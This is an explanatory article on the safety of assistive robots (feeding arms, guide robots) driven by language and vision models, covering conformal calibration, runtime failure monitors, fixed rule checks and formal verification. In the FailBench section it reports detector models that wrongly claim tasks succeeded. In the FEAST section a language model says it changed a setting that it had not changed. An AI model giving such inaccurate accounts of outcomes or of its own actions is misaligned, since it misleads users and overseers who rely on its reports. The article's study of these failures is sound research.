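In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls after vague requests such as "a few blocks". With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo stayed closer to the target than the alternatives, including one that prompted the model to output "certain" or "uncertain". In two experiments with real robots, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls and one was metal. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options, most likely first, until their combined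 probability passes a threshold that the researchers tuned to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Experiment | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
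| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking for help clearly improved results, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than Simple Set. But robots using it still asked for help in most trials, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the tasks ambiguous. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of a step but not whether the arm carries it out successfully.

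When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, planning success stayed at 87% but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. A worse confidence signal therefore doesn't invalidate the success guarantee, but it makes the robot ask the user more questions.

Later work tries to reduce those questions or apply the method to VLMs. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller answer sets and reports fewer requests for help than with other methods. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a VLM choose among descriptions of the outcomes of several possible movements, and calibrates that choice. *CPNav* (2026) builds the sets from a VLM's scores for navigation actions while a robot searches an unfamiliar building for an object. Failure detectors also use conformal thresholds.

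### What the guarantee assumes

The counting argument holds only if new requests resemble the calibration examples. A new kitchen, a dim lamp or a different user breaks that assumption, and the 95% figure may then be wrong without any warning. KnowNo also assumes that the written scene description is accurate and that the person always picks the right option. If the detector has listed the tofu as chicken, the robot can be certain about the wrong food. A person who is tired or has dementia may pick the wrong option.

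Even when every assumption holds, the 5% applies to all requests together, including those where the robot asks for help. If the robot acts without asking on half of its requests, all of the misses could fall in that half, making one in ten of those actions wrong. The guarantee also does not weight misses by harm, so giving the user potato instead of chicken counts the same as giving them a food they are allergic to.

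The average can also hide a group of people. Imagine 1,000 spoken requests, 900 of them clear and 100 from people with impaired speech. If the answer set contains the right option for all 900 clear requests and for 50 of the others, coverage is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

A robot can meet its overall target for including the right option exactly, yet leave that option out half the time for a person with impaired speech. That person might ask for tea and be offered peas or cheese. If cheese is the only option left, the robot fetches it without asking. The figures in this example are invented, but the mathematics does not rule them out. This weakness should worry makers of assistive robots most, because disabled users are often a small share of any general calibration set.

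### Calibrating for a group or a person

The direct solution is group-wise calibration, which computes a separate threshold from each group's own examples. At a 5% target, a group needs at least 19 examples, because with fewer, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list of scores. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest score, so a single unusual example can make the robot offer nearly every option. Ninety-nine would be a more sensible minimum. If one request in ten comes from someone with impaired speech, a random sample would need about 990 requests to include 99 of theirs, so recruiting those users directly makes more sense.

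Each group also needs to contain people with similar speech, since speech after a stroke can differ greatly from speech with cerebral palsy. The requests need to come from more than a few people, because 99 requests from three people mostly reflect how those three speak. The robot also needs a setting that determines which threshold to apply. The designer can keep that setting in ordinary software rather than in the prompt, because mentioning a disability in the prompt could change the model's other answers.

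Calibrating for one person avoids the grouping problem but shifts the work to the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples at home, with the user confirming what they meant by each request. If a slow speaker needs 30 seconds for each request and confirmation, 99 examples would take about 50 minutes.

Adaptive calibration spreads this effort over daily use by adjusting the working error level after each request:

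new level = old level + γ × (0.05 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the right option was absent and 0 if it was present, and γ sets how fast the level changes. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes the answer sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out at one miss in 20. This method can adapt to a voice that changes over months, but it controls only the long-run miss rate. It also needs accurate feedback, and a blind user who never learns that the robot fetched the wrong tin will register a success.

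Another approach makes the nonconformity score depend on the situation. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains a small network to compute the score from features of the scene and of the model's output. A designer might add a measure of speech clarity, but the network would still need examples of unclear speech to learn from, and coverage would again hold only on average.

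All these methods can equalise coverage, but the people whose requests the model interprets least accurately will still get the largest answer sets and the most questions. Better speech recognition would reduce both the misses and the questions, as would replacing speech with a switch or a screen of pictures.

### What a question costs

At the kitchen robot's rate of 67%, a 30-bite meal would bring 20 questions. An ordinary meal should be less ambiguous than those tests, but even a few questions matter to someone who needs half a minute to say a sentence. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

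(1 − p) × H > c

where p is the probability that the robot's first choice is right, H is the cost of acting wrongly and c is the cost of the question. Suppose a wrong bite wastes 60 seconds. For a user who answers in 20 seconds, the robot should ask when p is below 67%. For one who needs 50 seconds, it should ask only when p is below 17%, and otherwise offer the food and let the user refuse it. With a possible allergen, H is so large that the robot should nearly always ask. A single error target for every user and every food can't reflect these differences.

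Chewing also makes questions hard to time, because it interferes with voice and mouth-joystick control. The robot could settle the order of foods before the meal, as the SAVOR arm does, or accept answers through a switch. If the user doesn't answer, the robot should wait. The FEAST robot treats silence as agreement, which defeats the purpose of asking.

A blind user has to hear the options one after another and remember them, so short sets matter more than they would on a screen. The user knows what they want better than any model does, so they can answer "Thigh or nugget?", but they can't answer a question about their surroundings such as "Is the glass door ahead open?" KnowNo was built for questions about what the user wants, and Ren and colleagues note that it doesn't consider people supplying information about what the robot observes. A guide robot that is unsure about the door has to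 look from another angle, touch it or call a sighted helper, because the user is relying on it for the answer.

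## Can a monitoring model catch failures in time?

A robot that is confident enough to act without asking can still make mistakes, such as dropping a cup. A runtime monitor watches the robot as it works and raises an alarm or stops it. After the robot tries to pick up chicken with a fork, the monitor can check whether the fork holds any. During an attempt, it can detect that the arm has started to move erratically. It can also predict, before anything goes wrong, that a planned movement will carry hot soup over someone's lap.

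A monitoring model that detects failures only after an attempt ends can help the robot retry a missed bite, but it can't prevent spilled soup. Most of the careful measurements cover finished attempts, which are the easiest to test because researchers need only a recording and a label.

### Judging a finished attempt

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. About three quarters of the failures arose in ordinary operation. In most of the others, someone made the mistake on purpose or altered a recording of a success. Each of 13 detectors received the instruction and the recording and had to say whether the task had succeeded.

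Each score is a balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector identifies correctly, so chance is 0.50. Plain accuracy can mislead when most attempts have the same outcome. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, reached 80.6% accuracy in its developers' tests, but 79.7% of the attempts in the test set were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

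| Detector | Trained for | Mean of 13 sources | Contact-heavy assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General use | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General use | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General use | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General use | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General use | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 |
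| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General use | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The fourteenth source contains only failures, so balanced accuracy can't be computed for it. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong about one time in four, and its score varied by source from 0.60 on assembly to 0.90 on RoboFAC's recordings.

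In the assembly recordings, a person steers an arm that fits small parts onto a test board. Success may depend on whether a peg is fully inserted, which affects only a few dozen pixels of the image. Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of the errors and concluded that detectors usually notice when the arm moves the wrong object but usually miss it when the gripper closes on nothing. They didn't count the errors by type, so this explanation is weaker evidence than the scores. It is still worrying for feeding, because a fork that has pierced a nugget can look much like one resting against it.

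### A bias towards reporting success

The researchers also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in the test. It often identified the doubtful point and then reported success anyway. In one recording, the arm drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and every later frame shows the bowl empty, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another, two of three cameras show the grapes still on the table, but the model relied on the third view, in which the gripper seemed to hold them.

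This reading followed no fixed protocol and covered a single model. In just 30 recordings from the source that contains only failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 failures and Gemma recognised 22. When the researchers reran Gemini for a later experiment, with settings that reduced randomness, it recognised 17.

Longer reasoning didn't obviously help. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Harder recordings probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors.

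### Why specialist detectors did worse

In *FailBench*, all five models trained on robot failures scored below the general models they were built from when both answered the same prompt. The gap was tiny for two of them. The other three scored between 4 and 9 points lower, and ViFailback had the largest drop, from its base model's 0.675 to 0.587.

This is probably because each specialist model learned from one collection of recordings. Guardian beat its base model on the two sources its developers made. On the other eleven, it scored 0.596, below its base model's 0.639.

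Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) created such training data for *I-FailSense* by pairing half of their recordings of successful simulated tasks with a wrong instruction of the same kind. For example, the arm turns a pink block to the right, but the instruction is to turn it to the left. This method can produce thousands of failures with little effort, and it targets a real problem, an arm that competently does the wrong thing. Their detector reached 90% accuracy on such data and 74% on real recordings after a little extra training. The version in *FailBench*, trained only on simulated recordings, scored 0.50.

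The two results are consistent because in most of the *FailBench* failures, the arm attempts the right task but does it badly, so the detector faced both unfamiliar pictures and a different type of error. A robot maker can therefore learn little from a published accuracy figure unless the test recordings come from a robot and camera like its own and show the failures its robot typically makes.

### Small gains from voting and cropping

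The detectors tended to make different mistakes, so Navasardyan and colleagues tried a majority vote among the three best. It scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model in that comparison, and took about three times as much computation. The vote scored only 0.55 on assembly.

Cropping the picture helped about as much. A first model took four frames and the instruction, and drew a rectangle around the area that would show whether the task had succeeded. The detector then received only that area. Gemini's average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The score rose by almost 11 points on one simulated source and fell by 4.5 on a set of bin-picking recordings.

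The best assembly score in any of these experiments was 0.65, which Gemma reached when the software blacked out everything outside the rectangle. A closer view helps when the decisive object is small but visible, but it can't show whether a peg is seated if the gripper hides the hole.

### What 0.77 would mean over a thousand attempts

*FailBench* covers laboratory arms with two-fingered grippers working on tabletops. It includes no care tasks, so nobody knows whether a detector would also score 0.77 on tasks involving spoons, mouths and wheelchairs. Suppose it did, and that it judged 77% of failures and 77% of successes correctly. If 10% of 1,000 attempts fail, it catches 77 of the 100 failures and misses 23. It also misjudges 23% of the 900 successes, which adds 207 false alarms, so only 27% of its 284 alarms are real.

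In general, the share of alarms that are real is

r × f / (r × f + (1 − s) × (1 − f))

where f is the share of attempts that fail, r the share of failures the detector catches, and s the share of successes it recognises. As the robot gets better, this number gets worse. If only 1% of attempts fail, about 3% of the alarms are real.

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 can also come from very different detectors:

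| Detector | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 77% of both | 77 | 23 | 207 | 27% |
| Right on 60% of failures, 94% of successes | 60 | 40 | 54 | 53% |
| Right on 94% of failures, 60% of successes | 94 | 6 | 360 | 21% |

The choice of detector depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If it only checks the fork again, a false alarm delays the meal by a few seconds, and the third detector is attractive. If the arm withdraws from the user's mouth, the first detector would interrupt about six good bites in a 30-bite meal, and many users would ask someone to switch it off.

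The monitor still has some value. Without it, 10% of attempts fail unnoticed. With the first detector, about 3% of the attempts that raise no alarm are failures (23 of 716).

### Detecting a failure while the arm is moving

The *FailBench* detectors need only a recording and an instruction, so the same detector can in principle work with any robot. Other monitors read the robot's policy, the trained software (such as a VLA) that turns images into movements, and are designed to raise an alarm while the arm is still moving. Each of these monitors is tied to one policy, so a maker who replaces the VLA also has to adapt the monitor.

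Navasardyan and colleagues summarise several of these monitors. SAFE, from 2025, calculates a single failure score from a VLA's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it turns a picture into a movement. The score is meant to work across different tasks. A hidden state may change when the model encounters something unusual, even if the movement still looks normal on video.

FIPER, also from 2025, combines two signals. The first is how far the policy's internal summary of the scene is from familiar ones. The second is the entropy of its action chunks, the short sequences of movements that many policies generate at once. Entropy is high when the policy could equally well have produced very different movements. In a simplified example, the software samples eight chunks for reaching a cup. If all eight go round the left side of a bottle, the entropy is zero. If four go left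 and four go right, the entropy is one bit, and the arm may be about to hesitate or hit the bottle.

An arm can also fail while moving consistently, for instance by hovering beside the plate. Sentinel (2024) therefore combines a statistical check for erratic behaviour across successive actions with a VLM that checks the camera images for a lack of progress. A delay of several seconds from the VLM does little harm here, since a hovering arm is rarely urgent. But if the VLM has the bias towards success found in *FailBench*, it could mistake hovering for progress.

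Most monitors of this kind, including SAFE and FIPER, use conformal prediction to set their alarm threshold from successful runs alone, so developers don't have to collect failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce. If developers set the threshold so that 5% of successful runs raise an alarm, they can expect about 45 false alarms in 900 successes, as long as conditions stay the same. However, the threshold does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures. A monitor whose score barely differs between successful and failed runs could meet the 5% target and still miss nearly every failure.

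Conditions in a home change, and monitors that read hidden states become less accurate with clutter, different lighting, new objects or a reworded request. SAFECAST, from 2026, trains the monitor on altered versions of the same situations and recovers part of the lost accuracy. Another system, Foresight, adjusts its threshold as it runs.

Similar changes also made VLAs fail in the LIBERO-Plus tests, so a monitor that depends on the VLA's internal states may become unreliable just when the arm does. A sensor separate from the VLA and its cameras would provide a more independent check.

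### What force and sound can reveal

Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, built a feeding robot with such sensors but no VLM. The robot, a large two-armed PR2, held a bowl in one hand and a spoon or fork in the other, and put the food inside the user's mouth. A camera on the wrist located the mouth, but the utensil and the robot's hand could hide part of the face during delivery. Raising the camera only reduced the problem.

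The monitor therefore combined the camera with microphones, a force sensor at the utensil, touch-sensitive fabric on the arm, and measurements of joint position and motor current. It compared these signals with those from normal feeding. If they differed strongly, the arm stopped and returned to its starting position, keeping the spoon level so the food stayed on. A second program then estimated which of 12 common problems had occurred.

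Force sensors and microphones can catch things that a camera may miss. A spoon pressing on a tooth and a spoon just short of it can look the same to a wrist camera, but only the first produces a force. A microphone can pick up a shout or a loud crash wherever the camera is pointing, and the PR2 withdrew its arm if it detected a loud, unexpected sound during feeding. Force could also help with the assembly problem in *FailBench*. Four of its sources recorded force or sound, but the test gave the detectors only images, so it doesn't show how much these signals would have improved the scores.

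These sensors cause false alarms too. The touch-sensitive fabric could sometimes register contact where there was none, so Park and colleagues stopped it from influencing the arm's path. When one of the researchers ate with the robot on 22 days, 16 of 444 feeding attempts failed (3.6%), some because the monitor raised a false alarm.

Eight people with motor impairments then tried the robot in the laboratory. It fed them successfully in 99 of 100 attempts and failed once because a participant accidentally pressed the stop button. But the researchers had made the monitor less sensitive for this study to avoid false alarms, since someone stood ready to stop the robot. The result is therefore good evidence that the robot could deliver food, but weak evidence that the monitor would protect a person eating alone, who would need the more sensitive setting and have to put up with its false alarms.

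A sound sensor also protects some users better than others. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak, could not have shouted to make the robot withdraw when he used it to eat yogurt at home over three days. He controlled it with a head tracker and a one-button mouse, and during each movement the stop button filled the whole screen, so he could click anywhere to stop the arm. Evans also has difficulty swallowing. Stopping the arm does not help someone who already has food in their airway, and Park and colleagues suggest that robots for people at risk of choking may need an alarm that calls a caregiver.

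### Predicting a hazard before the robot moves

Some hazards can be spotted at the planning stage. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, show a VLM the scene and the instruction before the arm starts. The VLM first checks whether the task could cause irreversible harm and, if so, rejects it. Otherwise, it lists pairs of objects that must not be in certain positions relative to each other, such as a full cup above a laptop. Other software locates the objects in 3D and marks the risky region, and an obstacle-avoidance program steers the arm around it.

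This arrangement suits a slow model, but it can prevent only the hazards that the VLM lists, and it relies on the objects staying where the software located them. Detecting a cup that tips over partway through the movement still requires a monitor that runs during the movement.

### Warnings during navigation

For a moving robot, a warning has to arrive early enough to act on and late enough to mean something. Farooq and colleagues, whose models almost never recognised an unsafe camera frame, also tested whether the same models gave any warning beforehand. Their 25 recordings came from indoor robots and from one in outdoor crowds, and contained 86 unsafe events, such as contact or a near collision. A warning meant that the model labelled the situation "potentially unsafe". The least time the robot needs is

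required time = reaction time + speed / braking deceleration + safety margin

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes half a second to stop. Allowing another half second for reaction and half a second as a safety margin, the warning must come at least 1.5 seconds before the failure. The researchers counted a warning as actionable if it met this deadline and came no more than a set interval before it. They varied that interval from one to five seconds, and the table uses the most generous, five seconds.

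| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames with motion and laser data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

With six frames, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but only 18 of those warnings were actionable. A version given just two frames had the best result, with actionable warnings for 19 of the 86 events (22%), but this fell to nine with the one-second interval. A longer memory therefore did not reliably improve the timing.

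Farooq and colleagues argue that the models detect a developing risk but fail to recognise the unsafe moment itself, perhaps because the picture is blurred or blocked by then. That may be true, but frequent warnings could produce the same pattern. The table covers only what happened before unsafe events, so it leaves out warnings that no event followed, though their other results give a lower limit on these. About 71.6% of all frames were safe, yet InternVL with six frames labelled only 54.3% of frames correctly. Even if all its correct answers were on safe frames, it must have labelled at least 24% of the safe frames as potentially unsafe or unsafe. Slowing down each time would make a guide robot tiresome to use, and speaking each time would teach its user to ignore it.

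The correct labels in this study came mainly from distance and contact sensors. A robot that carries such sensors can detect a near collision without any VLM, so the VLM is useful only if it warns earlier or detects something that distance doesn't show. The study also used recordings, so the warnings couldn't affect what happened. A live robot that slowed down after a warning would have changed what happened next, for better or worse.

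### People close to the robot

Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, tested whether VLMs can judge from a single picture if a person is too close to a robot. They used 1,243 images from a mobile robot's camera, which people had sorted by eye into four levels of danger, from no risk to a person so close that a collision or discomfort was unavoidable without immediate action. Three small open models scored no better overall than random guessing. Before extra training, InternVL recognised 2.6% of the high-danger images, SmolVLM 1.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 39.5%.

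With a more detailed prompt and some training, Qwen's detection rate for highly dangerous images rose to 79%, but most of its high-danger labels were wrong. A high detection rate alone is weak evidence that a monitor works, because a program that labeled every image highly dangerous would catch 100% of these cases, though only 17.9% of its alarms would be right.

The models also had to draw a box around the person. Qwen's boxes were only slightly more accurate on the high-danger images it recognised than on those it missed (average overlaps of 0.49 and 0.46). A correct label therefore doesn't show that the model based it on the right person. This may not matter for an emergency stop, but a robot that steers away has to know where the person is.

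These models have 2 to 4 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a robot. Larger models might do better. A single image also can't show whether someone is approaching or walking away.

The four danger levels don't account for assistive robots that have to work close to their users. The user of a guide robot walks right beside it, and a feeding arm has to bring a fork to someone's lips. A rule based on distance would classify both people as in high danger all the time. A monitor for these robots has to distinguish contact the user wants from contact that will hurt, and at the mouth the difference may be a slight turn of the head or a few newtons of force.

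## Can fixed rules and formal checks keep a model's mistake from doing harm?

Models used as monitors make mistakes too, so designers limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. A program can reject any instruction that isn't on a short list, a simple controller can take over from a complicated one, and a feeding robot's fork can break before it pushes hard enough to injure someone. These safeguards work even when the model is wrong. But most of them rely on sensors, and the rules can permit an action the user didn't want.

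### What FEAST's language model may change

Users of the FEAST feeding robot can ask for changes in ordinary language, such as "Feed me as fast as you can". A language model (GPT-4o) turns each request into an edit to the robot's behaviour trees, which are step-by-step programs for tasks such as picking up a bite or offering a drink.

Jenamani and colleagues check every edit before the robot uses it. A program first confirms that the edit has the right form and refers only to steps and settings that exist. If it doesn't, the program returns the error to the model, up to three times. Safety rules then restrict each setting to a fixed range. Speed can be low, medium or high, and the wait before the robot continues by itself can be 5 to 100 seconds. The model may add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retraction of the arm from a position that the researchers have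 tested.

These limits worked when an occupational therapist asked the robot to hold a mouth wiper 3 centimetres from the face. The software rejected the request because the distance was outside the permitted range. But people choose the range, and the software can't determine whether their choice is safe. During the first home meal, the researchers lowered the minimum distance for food from 7 centimetres to 6 because one user needed it closer.

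Users can also invent gestures. The language model writes a short program to recognise the gesture, and the software tests the program on three to five examples of the gesture and three to five of other movements, which is a much weaker check than a fixed range. Both gestures that users created during the home meals scored 83%, or one mistake in six examples.

### Limits on the arm itself

Other safeguards don't depend on the language model. The software accepts a head position only inside a zone set for that user, so the robot stops if the camera picks up a caregiver's head behind the chair. During most movements, a program compares the measured torque at the arm's joints with the expected torque, and a large difference means the arm has hit something. When the robot puts food in the user's mouth, it switches to compliant control, which lets the arm yield if the user pushes against it.

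The fork's holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force and leaves only the fork tip in the user's mouth. The user and a researcher each have a stop button, and a separate program halts the robot if a sensor or button fails.

The breakaway holder is probably the easiest of these to verify, because it needs no camera or software. An engineer can measure the force needed to break each holder in a batch. The rule about forks is less clear. Jenamani and colleagues write that they allowed only the soft silicone fork for transfers outside the mouth, but the user who took food outside the mouth ate with a metal fork at every meal. They may have meant transfers inside the mouth.

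These safeguards do not prevent power faults. The arm fell once during an evaluation meal and once during another meal, which the researchers abandoned. They suspected a voltage drop both times. They report that the robot remained safe during the abandoned meal, and they tested the robot thoroughly before continuing.

### Six meals at home

To find out what the robot should let people change, the researchers showed videos of it to 21 care recipients, two of them co-authors, and discussed their needs in online sessions. The participants had conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it neared the head. Another has to eat slowly and has a tracheostomy tube. The requests fell into 46 types. By the researchers' own count, FEAST could meet 36 of these, compared with 17 for the robot Jonathan Ko used at home.

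The two co-authors, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, then each ate three meals at home with the robot: one alone, one while watching television and one with other people. Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take food from the fork. Howe has a spinal cord injury and needs the robot to put food inside his mouth.

| Meal | Picked up | Delivered | Researcher interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
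| Whitneck, alone | 24 of 25 | 14 of 17 | 7 |
| Whitneck, television | 22 of 27 | 11 of 11 | 2 |
| Howe, alone | 29 of 37 | 15 of 17 | 2 |
| Howe, in company (protein shake) | – | – | 2 |
| Howe, television | 19 of 21 | 18 of 19 | 4 |
| Whitneck, in company | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| Total | 106 of 122 (87%) | 70 of 76 (92%) | 18 |

The robot made many more successful pickups than deliveries only at the three meals with a dip. At the television meal with strawberries and whipped cream, it made exactly twice as many pickups as deliveries. The researchers therefore probably counted each dip as a pickup, which would mean the 106 pickups represent fewer than 106 separate bites.

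Most of the 18 interventions had little to do with the models. Seven were for hardware problems, including four caused by a damaged marker on the mug's handle. Most of the others were for a web page that stopped responding. One was to microwave Howe's food because he wanted it warmer. The total excludes three "pseudo-interventions". In one, a researcher stopped the robot after the food moved away while Whitneck was taking a bite.

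Both users rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. They were co-authors who had worked with the team since 2022, so they knew the robot far better than a new customer would. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the robot less tiring for them to use. The sample is also too small to give a precise success rate. The occupational therapist, who was new to the robot, adapted it to ten invented scenarios with two interventions, but did not depend on it for meals.

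### A permitted change that the user didn't want

The robot normally detected the end of a drink from a nod. When Whitneck leaned down to reach the straw, the software counted this as a nod, and the robot pulled the drink away too soon. She asked for a button instead: "Use button when completing a transfer when taking a sip". The language model applied the button to food and mouth wiping as well as drinks. All three settings were valid, so the edit passed every check.

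Whitneck asked the robot two questions about how transfers ended and made four more requests. The first request switched everything to sensors, and the next switched everything back to the button. The last request, which gave a separate setting for food, drinks and wiping, worked. The checks kept the robot within its limits throughout, but they couldn't detect the mistake because they compare an edit with the permitted edits, not with the user's intention.

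She could recover because the robot described its settings in words, but a language model writes those descriptions too. When the therapist asked the robot to deliver food without waiting for a signal, it said it would, although the software had changed only a confirmation page. A later question revealed that the robot was still waiting for an open mouth. An ordinary program that listed the current settings would report them more reliably.

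A third request did remove the open-mouth signal. That could help someone who can't open their mouth on cue, but it also means FEAST treats the signal as a preference rather than a fixed rule.

### A simple controller that can take over

Software can take a moment to check an edit to the settings, but it has to check the arm's movements as they happen, which engineers call runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, called Simplex. A high-performance controller, which could be a vision-language-action model (VLA), normally runs the robot. A monitor checks for danger and, when necessary, switches control to a much simpler controller designed for safety.

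The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still prevent harm. For a guide robot approaching a wall, the simple controller might just brake, and the distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. At 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 22.5 centimetres. At twice the speed it needs 70. The calculation holds however the VLA chose the movement, but it assumes that the brakes work and that the sensor can detect the wall. A laser that passes through a glass door would make the result useless.

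In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) applied Simplex to mobile robots that follow a path. Their system can choose among several trusted controllers, which gives the high-performance controller more room before the monitor intervenes. They report that the system stayed safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

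A safe fallback is harder to define for a feeding arm. Stopping makes sense when the fork is 10 centimetres from the face. Inside the mouth, a stopped fork is in the way if the user coughs, and a fork that pulls back may catch on their teeth. The arm probably needs a different fallback there, where FEAST's compliant control at least lets the user push the fork away.

In principle, a robot maker could replace the VLM in such a system without repeating the safety argument, because that argument depends on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems violates the conditions for doing this. For example, suppose engineers measured a monitor's error rate with a VLM that kept the arm out of the camera's view of the face. A new VLM that moves the arm across that view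 could make the same monitor fail more often.

### Writing a rule that a program can check

Temporal logic lets designers write rules about what may happen and when. *SafeMind* (2025) gives household examples: a blade must never spin while a hand is inside, someone must release the pressure before opening a pressure cooker, and a robot must turn off the stove within two steps.

For a feeding arm, a designer might require that the fork moves towards the mouth only while the user is ready:

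G (toward_mouth → ready)

G means "at every time step", and the arrow means "if … then". A weaker rule, G (start_transfer → ready), requires the user to be ready only when the movement starts, so the two rules give different results if the user turns away partway through.

| Time step | User | Fork | Ready at the start | Ready throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faces the robot, mouth open | Starts towards the mouth | Satisfied | Satisfied |
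| 2 | Faces the robot, mouth open | Keeps moving | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 3 | Turns to answer a friend | Keeps moving | Satisfied | Broken |

FEAST's default way of delivering food is closer to the weaker rule, because it locates the head once and then moves to a point in front of the mouth. The wearable-sensor system in *WAFFLE* is closer to the stronger rule, because it can stop the fork at any time if the user chews, talks or moves their head. But when its developers tested it on the FEAST robot, they made the arm finish the movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. In an earlier test, strictly enforcing the rule had kept food from people who were ready for it, because the software stopped when they opened their mouths in anticipation.

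A robot can also use such rules to choose between movements. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a learned policy proposes several short movements and another model predicts what each would change. A program tracks which parts of the rule the robot has satisfied and picks the movement that makes the most progress. The designer can add a restriction such as G ¬unsafe, which means "never unsafe".

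Turning safety requirements into formulas takes a lot of work. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, converted 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress into 117 formal ones. This took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. Of the 117, 82 require either an immediate response or a set order of events.

Vague words in the requirements had to be replaced with numbers. Corrective action "in a timely manner" became action within 30 seconds, and detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that missed one possible collision in ten would meet that requirement.

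A precise formula can also require less than its author intended. One requirement says that the robot must stop when it loses track of the user. Apart from a clause for the first moment, the formula is

G ((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped)

where ∧ means "and" and X means "at the next time step". This applies only at the moment when tracking is lost. A robot that stopped for one step and then carried on without tracking would still satisfy it, unless another rule prevented that.

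Software also found conflicts between the rules. One rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous command immediately, but others required it to first check the command in more than one way, such as through speech and a gesture. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction but don't report whether it removed every conflict.

### When the robot is wrong about "ready"

A program can't observe readiness directly. It receives a signal from a camera or another sensor, so engineers can prove only that

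G (toward_mouth → detected_ready)

The user needs to be ready whenever the robot moves toward their mouth, or G (toward_mouth → ready). This follows only if it is also true that the user is ready whenever the system detects readiness, or G (detected_ready → ready). No proof about the controller can establish this second condition, because it depends on sensors and human behaviour.

Suppose the user is ready 80% of the time when the robot checks. The detector recognises 95% of these moments but also reports "ready" in 10% of the others. The share of deliveries made to someone who isn't ready is then

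0.2 × 0.10 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 2.6%

or about two a day at 90 bites. These numbers are invented, but the controller would obey its proven rule on every one of those deliveries.

An open mouth, the usual signal for a feeding robot to bring a bite, works less well during conversation. In *WAFFLE*, all 15 participants without motor impairments found the timing of this signal appropriate when they ate alone, but only 11 did when they ate while conversing. With the wearable sensors, all 15 found the timing appropriate alone and 13 did in conversation. Howe had created one of his FEAST gestures, holding his mouth open for five seconds, because talking could trigger the standard signal.

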